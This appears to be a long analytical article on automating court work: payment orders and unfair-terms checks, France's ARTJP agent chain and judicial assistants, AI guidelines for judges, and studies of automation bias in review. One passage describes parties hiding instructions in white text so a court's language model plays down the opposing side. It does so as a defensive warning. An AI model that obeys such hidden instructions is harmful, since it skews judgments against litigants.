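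The leading case is *Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2012. A Spanish bank had lent a man €30,000 for a car at 7.95% interest, rising to 29% if he fell behind. He stopped paying, and the bank applied for a payment order. A judge in Sabadell declared the 29% rate void without waiting for an objection and replaced it with 19%. The bank appealed, arguing that a Spanish court could not void and replace the rate at the payment-order stage.

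The Court of Justice ruled that national law may not prevent a judge from examining whether a consumer contract term is unfair just because the consumer has not objected, if the judge already has the necessary information. It saw a significant risk that consumers would not object, because the time limit may be very short, a lawyer may cost more than the sum in dispute, they may not know their rights, or the creditor's application may tell them too little about the claim. The Sabadell judge was still wrong to replace the unfair term with a milder one, because a court must strike out an unfair term and may not rewrite it.

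In *Finanmadrid* (C-49/14), decided in 2016, no judge had reviewed the claim before the enforcement stage. A finance company claimed about €13,400 under another car loan. The court clerk admitted the claim and, when the borrowers did not respond, closed the case with a decree. The clerk had no power to check the contract for unfair terms. When the company asked a court in Cartagena to enforce the decree, the judge could not check them either, because Spanish law treated the matter as settled. The Court of Justice held that, under EU law, the court enforcing an order must be able to check the terms if the authority that issued it could not.

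A person handled the *Finanmadrid* claim at every stage, but this did not protect the borrowers, who needed someone with the power and the duty to read the contract. A clerk without that power was in much the same position as a program that checks a form. Ministries therefore have good reason to specify what a person must examine, because the procedure in Cartagena would have satisfied a rule that only required a person to be present.

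Since 2015, Spanish law has required the clerk to refer a business's claim against a consumer to a judge, who checks for unfair terms before payment is ordered. A judge who finds one can propose an order for a lower amount. This step conflicts with the most ambitious plans for automation. Julià-Pijoan describes admission as a check of fixed requirements and expects that filing, admission and the order to pay could become one almost instant operation. That would work when a wholesaler claims against a shop, but when a bank claims against a borrower, merging the steps would remove the judge's check.

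The form must also include enough information for the check. In *Bondora* (C-453/18 and C-494/18), decided in 2019, an Estonian online lender had applied to Spanish courts for European payment orders, a standard EU procedure for cross-border claims. The application form does not require the creditor to attach the contract. The Court of Justice held that a court may ask the creditor for the contract's terms to check whether any are unfair. Designing a filing form that omits the contract makes this check impossible in the first instance, even for a diligent judge.

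Courts can also find out why a defendant has not answered a claim. UIHJ reports that the 2025 Crystal Scale Prize, which CEPEJ awards for good practice in courts, went to a Dutch project that appoints debt officers in courts to identify people with debt problems early and help them. Spain's payment-order automation received a special mention. The two projects would complement each other well, because a system that processes thousands of unanswered claims can also identify people who have left several unanswered.

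### What fixed rules can still do

The unfair-terms cases have little effect on claims between businesses, and a state could automate those claims from filing to enforceable order if it had a reliable way to serve the papers. Consumer claims are difficult to automate because the legal test depends on good faith, which no programmer can translate into a formula. Under the EU directive of 1993, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between them to the consumer's detriment.

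Courts and legislatures have, however, turned parts of the test into numbers. In 2015 Spain's Supreme Court held that default interest on an unsecured personal loan is unfair if it exceeds the ordinary rate by more than two percentage points. The default rate on the car loan in *Banco Español de Crédito* was 21 points above the ordinary rate, so a simple rule would have caught it. Germany bars lenders from using its payment-order procedure for consumer credit if the annual rate was more than twelve points above the official base rate when the parties signed. Claims on those loans go to an ordinary court, where a judge will see them.

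The table shows how the work on a consumer claim could be divided.

| Point to check | What a fixed rule can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Form and sum | Reject empty fields and wrong totals | Unusual claims that do not fit the form |
| Default interest | Compare the rate with a legal ceiling | Lower rates that may be unfair for other reasons |
| Other terms | Find wording that a court has already struck out | New wording |
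| The lender's check on the borrower | Confirm that the file contains one | Whether it was adequate |
| Service | Send the order and record the date | Doubtful delivery |
| Silence | Count the days and look for an objection | Excuses for a late objection |

A rule can safely stop a claim or send it to a judge, because a false alarm at worst delays the bank. Letting a rule clear a claim is riskier. A contract may pass every test on the list and still contain an unfair term that no court has considered, and lenders will soon learn what is on the list. If Spanish law treats a default rate two points above the ordinary one as acceptable, many lenders will set it at exactly two points and recover the difference through fees. A ministry could let software reject claims without a judge and still require a judge to read those that pass, although this would save much less than the 60% of civil cases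 might suggest.

Estonia's answer is to check more before the case begins. Lauri's slides describe an AI that examines documents before they reach a judge. In consumer credit cases, it also checks for responsible lending, meaning whether the lender properly assessed the borrower's ability to repay. The slides place this AI between the tools in current use and the "next step", so it is unclear whether courts use it yet. The lending check addresses a legal duty, since the Court of Justice held in *OPR-Finance* (C-679/18, 2020) that courts must examine on their own initiative whether a lender made that assessment.

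The Estonian check covers only part of the problem, because a lender can assess a borrower's income carefully and then charge her 29% for a late payment. It also replaces fixed rules with a learned estimate at the point where the debtor is least likely to notice a mistake. Its effect depends most on who receives the result. A bank that learns the income assessment is missing can add the document and file again, which improves the claim but does little for the borrower, whereas a judge can treat the missing document as a reason to refuse the order.

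## Preparing the file and drafting the judgment

When a borrower contests the bank's claim for €6,000, a judge decides whether the borrower owes the money. Before that, someone has to read the contract, the bank statements and the letters to see whether the claim is in order and what the parties disagree about. Clerks and judges still do most of this work. As software takes over more of it, judges more often base their decisions on what a system has found in the papers.

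### Six steps in a French debt case

The French consumer-credit project is called ARTJP, short for Automation Of Routine Tasks In Judicial Proceedings. It began in October 2025 and has two years to run. Djemni-Wagner explained in Šibenik that the team first studies mass litigation and designs a solution, then builds a prototype to test the design, and finally writes technical specifications for introducing the system in the courts. For the first stage, the team visited courts in Lille, Lisieux, Rouen and Saint-Denis on the island of Réunion, and sent a questionnaire to Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Estonia.

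If the project keeps to this plan, it will end in October 2027 with a prototype and a specification, and courts will wait longer for a system they can use on real cases. Djemni-Wagner gave no accuracy figures in June 2026. The 2030 target of automating 20 to 25% of routine tasks is also modest, since people would still do at least three-quarters of them.

The design is a chain of six AI agents, programs that each carry out one step and pass the case on. On Djemni-Wagner's slides, a person validates the result of every step. The first agent turns the scanned papers into text and checks the documents. The second works out whether the bank sued in time, the step that best shows why the designers split the work between two technologies.

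In France, a consumer lender has two years to sue, counted from the first missed instalment that the borrower has not since paid. A later payment normally goes towards the oldest instalment still owing, so the two years may start later than the first missed payment. Suppose the borrower pays €200 on the tenth of each month. She misses March 2024, pays from April to July, and then stops. April's payment covers March, May's covers April, and so on until July's covers June. The first instalment still unpaid is the one due on 10 July 2024, so the bank has until 10 July 2026.

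Every bank lays out its statements differently, so no programmer could write one rule that finds the payments in all of them. A language model can usually find them because it has learned from a lot of text how such documents are worded. ARTJP uses the model only to list the payments and leaves the counting to a fixed function, so the model cannot make up the deadline.

The list can still be wrong. If the bank sues on 24 June 2026, it is in time. But if the model misses one of the four payments on a faint scan, the function will date the first unpaid instalment to 10 June 2024 and report that the claim is two weeks late. The opposite error is just as easy. A statement may show a direct debit on 10 August and, several lines further down, its rejection for lack of funds. If the model picks up only the debit, the function counts a fifth payment and extends the bank's deadline by a month.

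Of these two errors, the one against the bank is more likely to be discovered. A bank that loses €6,000 over a missing payment will produce the statement and complain. A borrower who loses because of a payment she never made probably won't notice, since she would have to know the two-year rule and redo the count. A court with limited time for checking should therefore spend more of it on claims that the system marks as in time.

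The third agent identifies the parties. This matters because lenders often sell unpaid debts, and a company that buys one must show that it owns the claim. The fourth checks whether the signature is valid. A program can confirm that a signature or an electronic certificate is present, but if the borrower says her former partner signed in her name, a judge has to decide whom to believe.

The last two agents look for missing documents and calculate the debt. These are separate steps in the chain, but the amount owed can depend on which documents are missing. If the lender cannot show that it checked the borrower's ability to repay, French law lets the judge take away all or part of its right to interest. Suppose the borrower took out €8,000 and has paid back €3,000, and the lender claims €6,000, including €1,000 of interest. She owes €6,000 if the lender keeps its interest, €5,500 if it loses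 half, and €5,000 if it loses all of it. Choosing between these sums is part of the judgment, so no function can do it. The system could usefully calculate all three and let the judge choose, but a single figure in the "amount owed" box would suggest that there was nothing left to decide.

Small error rates also add up over several steps. If each step were right 98% of the time and errors at different steps were independent, all six would be right in 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of cases. With 300,000 cases a year, some 34,000 files would contain at least one mistake. The 98% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a ministry should ask for the error rate of the whole process as well as of each step.

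Human validation is meant to catch these mistakes, but it takes time. Six checks in each of 300,000 cases make 1.8 million checks a year. At two minutes each, they would take 60,000 hours, the work of about 37 full-time staff. If the courts don't provide that time, they will be under pressure to shorten the checks. Even with enough time, the checks may not work.

The project proposes that banks submit their documents through a special interface, using a small number of standard templates. This may prevent some misreadings because the model would have less to extract from scans, as with Spain's form for payment orders. But the court would then rely on dates typed in by the claimant, who has a stake in them, so someone would still need to check at least some of them against the statements.

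### What the French assistants read and write

The French justice ministry is also testing three assistants that use generative AI. The most widely used, Mon Assistant Justice, came about because court staff were already putting work into public chatbots. Djemni-Wagner called a ban unrealistic and the public platforms far too risky for judicial data. The ministry's version runs in a secure environment in France, and more than 10,000 pilot users use it to draft notes, summarise documents and reword texts. The ministry does not intend it for legal research or for decisions.

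Mon Assistant Pénal works much more directly with the evidence. A judge uploads a complete criminal file, which may have thousands of pages and include scans and photographs. The tool identifies the type of offence, selects the records that seem to answer a set of questions suited to that offence, and writes a structured summary. According to Djemni-Wagner, about 50 criminal judges have had access since 24 March 2026, in a pilot with the Paris court of appeal and the prosecution service.

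Each statement in the summary has to link to the page it came from. Djemni-Wagner said that a summary without sources is unacceptable in court, and CEPEJ wants systems to indicate the specific source of every statement they generate. A language model can write a fluent account of something a witness never said, and without a link the judge would have to search the whole file to find out. The summary is also not evidence. The parties have had the chance to challenge the witness statement, but they may never have seen the model's version of it. A link only helps if the judge opens it and reads enough of the page to see whether it supports the statement.

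Mon Assistant Civil compares the two sides' submissions and lists what they agree on, what they dispute, and each side's arguments and claims. Djemni-Wagner did not say how many people use it. In her slides, she describes its aim as "deliberately modest" and says it is not meant to draft a decision. But in her speech, she said it will be able to write a first version of the statement of the dispute and, in repetitive cases, work from the judge's own templates.

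In France, the statement of the dispute is part of the judgment. It sets out what each party asks for and why, and the judge then answers it in the reasons. A court that fails to answer one of a party's arguments risks having its judgment quashed. A tool that writes this statement influences which arguments the judge answers, even though it does not choose the winner.

### What a summary leaves out

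Source links let a judge check what a summary contains, but not what it leaves out. The criminal assistant is likely to leave some facts out because it uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search picks out the passages that seem to match a question and passes only those to the language model. If a fact appears only in other passages, it cannot reach the summary, however good the model is.

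Suppose a 3,000-page robbery file contains a neighbour's statement, on page 2,140, that the suspect's brother often borrowed his car. The standard questions for a robbery cover who was present, what was taken and whether anyone carried a weapon, but not who else drove the car. The summary correctly reports that a camera filmed the suspect's car near the shop, and links to the right record. A judge who opens every link will find no mistake and may never ask about the brother.

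Judges and the assistants who write memos for them also miss things when they read a file, but a judge leafing through the papers may come across the neighbour's statement without looking for it. Different readers also miss different things, whereas a tool given a badly chosen set of questions will leave the same kind of fact out of every robbery file it summarises. An appeal judge using the same tool might miss that fact again.

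The defence lawyer is the best protection, because he reads the file for his own purposes and can bring up the brother at the hearing. That protection is weakest in small civil cases. A borrower without a lawyer may mention, in one sentence of a four-page defence letter, that the bank agreed by telephone to suspend her payments. If the civil assistant does not list this as a disputed point, the judge may not ask the bank about the call.

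The courts of Quebec have tried to deal with this by separating two kinds of selection. Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, signed on 31 August 2026 by the chief judges of the province's courts, allows a tool to help with descriptive selection. This means restating what someone said or wrote, and in what order, which the judge can check at the source. Only the judge may carry out normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

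The Quebec distinction works for a chronology of events the judge has already picked out, which is one of the uses the guidelines allow. It works less well for summaries. Reducing 3,000 pages to ten leaves out more than 99% of the text, and choosing what to keep is a judgement about relevance even if every remaining sentence is purely descriptive. The shorter the summary compared with the file, the less a court can rely on the distinction.

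Parties may also try to cause omissions. CEPEJ and the Quebec courts both warn of instructions hidden in documents, for example in white text on a white page, which a person would not see but a language model would read. A claimant could use them to make a tool play down the other side's arguments. Since the parties supply most of the file in a civil case, courts need to screen documents for hidden text before a model reads them.

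A court could measure omissions by asking experienced judges to read 50 closed files in full and list the facts they needed for the decision, then counting how many of those facts appear in the tool's summaries. This would take time, but a ministry would learn much more from it than from the number of users, the main figure France has given for its pilots.

### From summaries to draft judgments

Most courts that use generative AI still use it for summaries and editing, according to CEPEJ's October 2025 survey. Just over half the users had tools made or adapted for courts, and some used these alongside standard products.

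The survey's figure of 46% of respondents reporting some use is only a rough guide. CEPEJ reports 33 respondents, each apparently representing a state, but no whole number out of 33 rounds to 46%, since fifteen would be 45% and sixteen would be 48%. The percentage may count individual members of CEPEJ's network, several of whom can come from one country. A little under half of those who answered reported some use, but the survey does not give a reliable number of countries.

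Plans had advanced by the following summer. Estonian courts already use AI to translate, transcribe hearings and anonymise judgments. Lauri's slides present drafting as the next step, starting with procedural documents and hearing summaries and later including first drafts of judgments. Lauri expects drafting tools to give judges more time for legal reasoning. But drafting a judgment includes working out its reasoning, unless the judge has already done that and the tool only puts it into words.

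Her last topic was "Case Outcome Probability & Citizen Guidance". If this means telling people how likely they are to win, it could affect cases that no judge ever sees. A borrower who learns that people in her position win one case in five may decide not to object to a payment order, even though her own defence is good. The forecast would then have much the same result for her as a judicial decision, although it would not be called one. It would be based on past cases, in which many borrowers lost because they did not reply or had no lawyer.

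Croatia calls its plans "predictive justice". Crnčec described AI models that the ministry wants to build into eCase, the courts' case management system. The models would predict for the public how long a case will take and what it will cost. For judges, they would analyse case law, summarise cases and draft decisions. Forecasts of time and cost raise fewer objections than forecasts of who will win, though they may also discourage people from suing.

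Besides saving judges typing, the Croatian plans promise more consistent and more objective decisions, with less risk of "subjective errors". If a draft follows the majority of earlier judgments, and the ministry regards departures from the majority as a risk, judges may feel they have to justify disagreeing with the draft. Croatia's non-binding guidelines for judges appear more cautious. They list text drafts, research and language editing among reasonable uses, and the outcomes of cases among the uses to avoid. A draft decision falls into both groups, because it is a text that contains an outcome.

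An experiment at the local court in Frankfurt suggests one way round the problem. Airline passengers bring thousands of claims there for delayed and cancelled flights, and the court has tested a tool called Frauke that extracts the flight details from the submissions and offers standard passages from earlier judgments. EU law fixes the compensation by distance, so much of the text of one judgment can be reused in the next. The dispute is often about whether an extraordinary event, such as a storm, excuses the airline. If the judge decides that point first and then chooses the matching passages, the tool saves writing time without suggesting who should win. A tool that delivers a complete draft before the judge has read the submissions suggests an outcome before the judge has decided, even if the final text is identical.

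The Cour de cassation has been more hesitant about drafting tools than any of these ministries. In 2025 its working group found no need for decision aids, partly because the court's judges are so specialised. It thought drafting tools had great potential in series of similar cases but also raised major ethical, legal and technical problems, and it concluded that the ethical questions grow with a tool's effect on the decision. It wanted people to stay involved at every stage, from analysing the file to writing the judgment, and AI to help only occasionally, at the judge's request.

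ARTJP would not meet that last condition. Its agents are designed to process each file automatically, so the judge would find the limitation period and the amount already calculated. A ministry may reasonably decide that 300,000 debt cases need a different rule from appeals to a supreme court. But it should then make clear that AI has become part of the procedure and is no longer an aid the judge asks for.

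### The rules judges set for themselves

Courts have begun to write their own rules on how judges may use AI. CEPEJ's web page *Cyberjustice and AI* collects such texts, including guidance from the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia and Ukraine, an April 2026 position paper by the presidents of Germany's higher courts, and a 2024 policy by the Spanish committee that coordinates court technology. In Spain, the 2023 decree-law's rules on assisted acts already cover part of the subject.

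France's Council of State, its highest administrative court, published a charter in December 2025, and the council responsible for the judiciary added general provisions on AI to its code of conduct in the same month. The Court of Cassation followed on 22 October 2026. Its *IA : la Cour se dote d’une charte éthique* (2026) announces a charter that regulates AI use beyond what legislation requires, because of the particular role of a judge of cassation.

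Djemni-Wagner had outlined this charter four months earlier, when it was still in preparation. Judges would be free not to use AI. Those who used it would have to think about the case themselves first, verify what the AI proposed, and take responsibility for the output as their own. The charter would also make training compulsory and exclude AI from certain fields, which the outline did not name.

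The Quebec guidelines are stricter about which tasks judges may use AI for. They advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, or writing any part of the reasons. Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the press release of 4 September, describes them as recommendations. The guidelines followed a newspaper report in March that a Quebec decision had cited nonexistent case law, which raised the suspicion that a judge had used AI, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

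Even the permitted uses are restricted. A judge may obtain a descriptive summary of a witness's testimony, but should not give a tool any notes on a pending case or any confidential or identifiable data, and should not submit recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for them. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material connected with a judge's deliberation falls outside the protected categories. These restrictions exist largely because Quebec's courts have no approved tool of their own, so they may relax once there is one. The guidelines' ban on delegating decisions, however, applies to any system, no matter how sophisticated.

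Federally appointed judges in Quebec must also consider a second set of guidelines. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the Canadian Judicial Council, made up of the country's senior judges, replaced its 2024 guidelines on 20 October 2026. The new edition sorts uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited. The table compares it with the Quebec guidelines and with CEPEJ's.

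| Use | Quebec courts | Canadian Judicial Council | CEPEJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding facts, law or credibility | Advised against | Prohibited | Judges should not delegate it |
| Summarising documents | Descriptive summaries only, checked at the source | Permitted, with a later check | Permitted, with a check against the original |
| Finding inconsistencies in the evidence | Advised against | Limited, with independent verification | AI may help in an investigation but not replace assessment at trial |
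| Writing the reasons | Advised against | AI may improve the form of a text the judge has written | AI may propose drafts in highly standardised cases |
| Telling the parties | No duty | Generally unnecessary when a judge uses AI individually | Parties have a right to know which elements AI assisted |

All three leave the assessment of evidence and the legal reasoning to the judge, as does the outline of the French charter. Morocco's judicial council has gone a little further. In a circular of 30 November 2026, described in Le360's *Le Conseil supérieur du pouvoir judiciaire encadre l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), it allows AI for preparation and research but forbids judges to use AI results in forming their conviction about a case. Judges will find that hard to follow, since preparing a file is meant to help them form that conviction.

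The agreement also weakens on particular tasks. Under one set of guidelines, a judge of Quebec's Superior Court should not use software to find contradictions between two witness statements, but under the other the judge may do so with verification. The guidelines differ in the same way on translating draft reasons. Both texts prohibit or advise against assessing credibility with AI, so the disagreement is about whether comparing statements is part of that assessment. It probably is when the software selects the contradictions that matter, while a plain list of every difference between the statements is easier to defend.

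The sharpest disagreement is over disclosure. CEPEJ wants courts to document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making and gives the parties a right to know which elements of a decision it assisted. The Court of Cassation's outline says there is no duty to disclose. Djemni-Wagner presented the charter as inherited from CEPEJ, but the charter took the opposite position on disclosure. The Canadian council puts the duty on courts, which must be open about the systems they deploy.

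One argument for the French and Canadian view is that judges do not tell the parties which textbook they consulted or which assistant wrote a memo, and they answer for the judgment either way. Another is that if judges had to report every use, losing parties might appeal over something as minor as corrected punctuation. These arguments are convincing for spelling and style but much weaker for a tool that processes the file, because a party who does not know that a summary exists cannot point out that it omits her telephone call with the bank.

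Disclosure therefore matters most for tools that select or calculate facts, and it need not be burdensome for them. In an ARTJP case, the court could send both sides a one-page list of the payments, dates and sums the system extracted, and ask them to correct it before the judge decides. The bank would soon find a payment the model had missed, and the borrower would see, perhaps for the first time, that the list included an August 2024 payment she never made.

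## When a judge's approval amounts to control

After the parties have corrected the list, a judge still has to approve what the software produces from it. Nearly every rule described so far relies on this approval, and under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the quality of the approval may determine whether the law treats the result as an automated decision.

Approval gives a judge control only if she would notice a wrong draft and is free to reject it. Her signature proves neither.

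### How a proposal influences its reader

Automation bias often develops because a system has been right many times before. Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first figure someone sees pulls their later estimate towards it, even if they know the figure is irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration with lawyers, an experiment that Englich and colleagues published in 2006. Experienced German legal professionals read about a shoplifter, then threw two dice that the researchers had loaded before proposing a sentence. Those who threw a total of three proposed about five months in prison on average, and those who threw nine proposed about eight.

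Other researchers have found similar effects in judges. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* mentions a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and other biases influenced their decisions, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists several more.

Unlike a throw of the dice, a figure that a good tool puts in a draft judgment is relevant and usually right, so it is sensible for a judge to give it weight. The danger is that she gives it just as much weight when it is wrong.

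*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, measures the two effects separately, and a court could copy the method. Each participant makes one estimate alone and another after seeing the system's. The anchoring score is the distance between the participant's two estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the system's. Suppose a judge working alone would have denied the lender all interest and ordered the borrower to pay €5,000. The system proposes €6,000, and the judge orders €5,600. She has moved €600 and is still €400 away, so her score is 600 ÷ (600 + 400) = 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that she kept her original figure, and 1 that she adopted the system's.

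The researchers measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a participant was right alone but wrong after seeing the system's wrong answer. Both measures require a record of what the person thought beforehand. Courts don't normally keep one, so they cannot know how much their tools influence their judges.

### Trials with real judges

Some of the best evidence on judges comes from the United States, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a promise to return or to demand a cash deposit. Many courts give the judge a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses age and criminal record to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new offence, and a formula turns the estimates into a recommendation.

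In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this experiment.

When a judge demands cash from someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released on a promise, so nobody can count the needless demands. Because assignment was random, about the same share of people in both groups would have stayed out of trouble after release. If the judge released more of those people when the score was available, she must have demanded cash needlessly from correspondingly fewer. The researchers can therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

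The study found that the judge's error rate was about the same with the PSA score as without it. The score did have some influence, as her decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases without it and about 25% with it. Following the recommendation every time would have led to worse decisions than the judge's own, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. If a court had measured success by how often judges agreed with the tool, it would have recorded progress in Dane County even though accuracy had not changed.

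Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results as an illustration of their method. An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect but some sign that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

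A larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, found even more disagreement. Judges there decide from documents, without a hearing, much as a court does in an undefended debt case. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges demanded cash against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. These figures are equivalent to roughly 80% and 72% of the cases in which the PSA recommended release. Seeing the score had some effect, but judges still rejected most of the recommendations to release.

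These results are evidence against the fear that judges will approve whatever a machine gives them. But a judge who receives a bail score must still make a decision, whereas a draft judgment already contains one, and she can finish the case by signing it. A draft may therefore influence her more than a score, and the bail trials cannot show whether it does.

A field experiment in Pakistan comes closer to drafting, because it tested JudgeGPT, an assistant that helps judges with research and drafting. JudgeGPT combines OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 130,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. One received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. According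 to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), the tool and suitable training together raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments.

That result is encouraging because the participants were working judges with real cases, but it may not carry over to Europe. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* adds that they have no support staff. An AI assistant probably helps such a judge more than it helps one who already has clerks and templates. We also can't tell from stable average quality how many wrong drafts the judges caught.

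### Checking debt claims in Los Angeles

The study closest to the French debt cases comes from Los Angeles, where companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors and only 6% of defendants respond. Court staff spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment. In that time, they have to check more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had given judgment for the company. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them, for example because the company had sued too late, and reduced the sum in another 10%. The team had chosen 92 of the cases from the requests for judgment, and six of those had a defect serious enough for refusal, but the court had refused none of them. People had manually reviewed and approved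 all of these judgments, so approval can fail to provide control even without AI.

The team then built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages it relies on. They tested it with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and worked about a quarter faster. The gains were largest where the work was searching through papers. For example, accuracy on whether the company had sued in time rose from 78% to 88%.

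The results for defective files are less even. Students without help spotted 11 of the 18 requests that asked for too much money, and students with help spotted 17. But of the 11 files with defects that should have ended the case, students without help spotted eight and students with help spotted nine. Both groups missed three of the six files in which the company had failed to prove that it owned the debt.

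The students relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. Even so, their checking did little to improve on the tool's own accuracy. On the time limit, the tool was right in 87% of cases alone and 88% with a student. On whether the request matched the original claim, it was right in 93% of cases alone and 91% with a student. The students gained more accuracy from the tool than they added to it. A ministry should not assume that adding a reviewer to a fairly accurate system will remove most of its remaining errors.

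The students also worked in better conditions than the staff, with a checklist and more than twice the time. The study cannot show how the students would have performed after six months of similar files.

### What five minutes per draft can catch

A calculation with invented rates shows how much depends on the time reviewers have to check each draft. Suppose a system produces 300,000 draft judgments a year and 9,000 of them (3%) contain a material error, meaning one that changes who wins or how much is owed. If reviewers spend five minutes on each draft and catch 60% of the errors, they correct 5,400 drafts, and 3,600 wrong judgments go out. The reviewing takes 25,000 hours, or the work of about 16 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year each.

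We can estimate the effect of more time by assuming that each additional five minutes catches 60% of the remaining errors, and that half that time catches proportionally fewer.

| Minutes per draft | Hours a year | Full-time staff | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12,500 | 8 | 3,308 | 5,692 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 16 | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 31 | 7,560 | 1,440 |
| 15 | 75,000 | 47 | 8,424 | 576 |

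Each extra minute of review catches fewer errors. Catching one error takes about 4.6 hours of work in the first five minutes of each review, about 12 hours in the next five, and about 29 in the last five. A ministry that cuts review time from five minutes to two and a half saves eight posts and lets through about 2,100 more wrong judgments a year. Those errors would not show up in the statistics, which would still record human approval of all 300,000 judgments.

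The table probably overstates how many errors long checks catch, because its figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer can find any error by reading for longer. If the model missed a payment on a faint scan, the draft will still look consistent, and a reviewer who spends fifteen minutes on the draft alone will not find the mistake. If a third of the errors are of this kind, at least 3,000 will remain however long the reviewer spends on the draft. The reviewer can find them only by checking the bank statements.

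Better software would make fewer errors, but it might also make reviewers less alert. At five minutes per draft and a 3% error rate, a reviewer meets a wrong draft about every two and three-quarter hours. At 1%, she meets one about every eight hours. If she still caught 60% of the errors, 1,200 would get through, but if she caught only 40% because she had stopped expecting mistakes, 1,800 would. That is still half the original number, so the better tool is worth having, but her approval would contribute less to the result.

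### A conviction annulled in Esquel

In October 2025 the criminal appeal chamber in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a conviction because the trial judge had used a generative AI assistant to write the judgment. The judge's signature did not show that he had done the reasoning himself. He had left in the text a line from the assistant's reply, which offered a re-edited section without citations, ready to copy and paste.

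The chamber could not tell how much of the judgment came from the assistant, so it could not establish whether the judge had weighed the evidence and reasoned his way to the verdict or had left that to the assistant. It held that a judge may not delegate this work, and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

The ruling is useful because the court examined the judge's reasoning and not only his signature. But this safeguard depends on luck, because an appeal court would have nothing to notice if a judge relied on the assistant just as heavily but deleted the telltale line. A court could keep the system's draft and compare it with the final judgment, but identical texts would not prove that the judge had failed to think, since the draft may have been right. Many judges would also object that such records expose their deliberations, which the law in many countries keeps secret.

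Pakistan's Supreme Court has similarly said that AI must not undermine human autonomy in judicial decisions, according to the Daily Times. The court accepted that AI may support research and generate drafts, but warned of automation bias. It referred to the same assistant that Mehmood and colleagues tested.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A judge can resist anchoring by forming her own view before she sees the system's. She might note whether the bank sued in time and whether it should keep its interest before opening the draft. The evidence for this comes from outside the courts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on subjects that included skin cancer, fake videos and the likelihood of rearrest. When people had already reached a correct answer and the system then gave them a wrong one, they kept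 their own in 80% of cases. But when they were wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases.

Berger and colleagues recommend a different arrangement, in which a person and the system answer separately and a second person decides when the two disagree. They calculated that it would be right 4.45 percentage points more often than ordinary advice. But when the system was wrong in these disputes, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. The arrangement does better overall because the system was right in 77% of cases, so siding with it was usually correct. A court mainly concerned with stopping wrong drafts would do better to have the first judge write down her answer before seeing the system's. Recording that answer would also give the court the data it needs to measure automation bias.

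This safeguard takes time, and automation saves less of it if the judge does the whole job herself first. A court could apply the safeguard only to the one or two points that decide the case. In a debt claim, these would usually be the time limit and the lender's right to interest.

Links to sources work by making an output easy to check, so that readers need not take it on trust. The Los Angeles assistant provided them as highlighted quotations, but every student who had the assistant also had the links, so its results cannot show how much the links contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite better evidence from an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. Highlighting the relevant passages in a legal complaint cut the time for the task by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries, which ministries are now testing, improved neither speed nor quality on their own.

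Links to sources do little to help a judge spot a slanted draft, because such a draft can cite real sources and quote them correctly. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, a report on a 2026 webinar about judges who use generative AI, describes invented citations as relatively easy to catch with existing tools. It gives a harder example, in which a model describes employment discrimination law in a way that favours employers because their lawyers publish more commentary online. A judge is more likely to notice the slant if she also asks the tool to make the employee's case, or reads the employee's submissions first.

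CEPEJ's rule that judges need not justify departing from a system's output spares them extra work when they reject a draft. If accepting a draft took one click and rejecting it took a page of explanation, a judge with forty files to finish would tend to accept. None of the trials above tested the effect of requiring an explanation, so the case for the rule rests on common sense. The drawback is that developers lose explanations that would help them find where the tool fails. An optional box for reporting errors would collect some of that information without putting pressure on the judge. She must still give the parties reasons for her judgment, whether or not she followed the draft.

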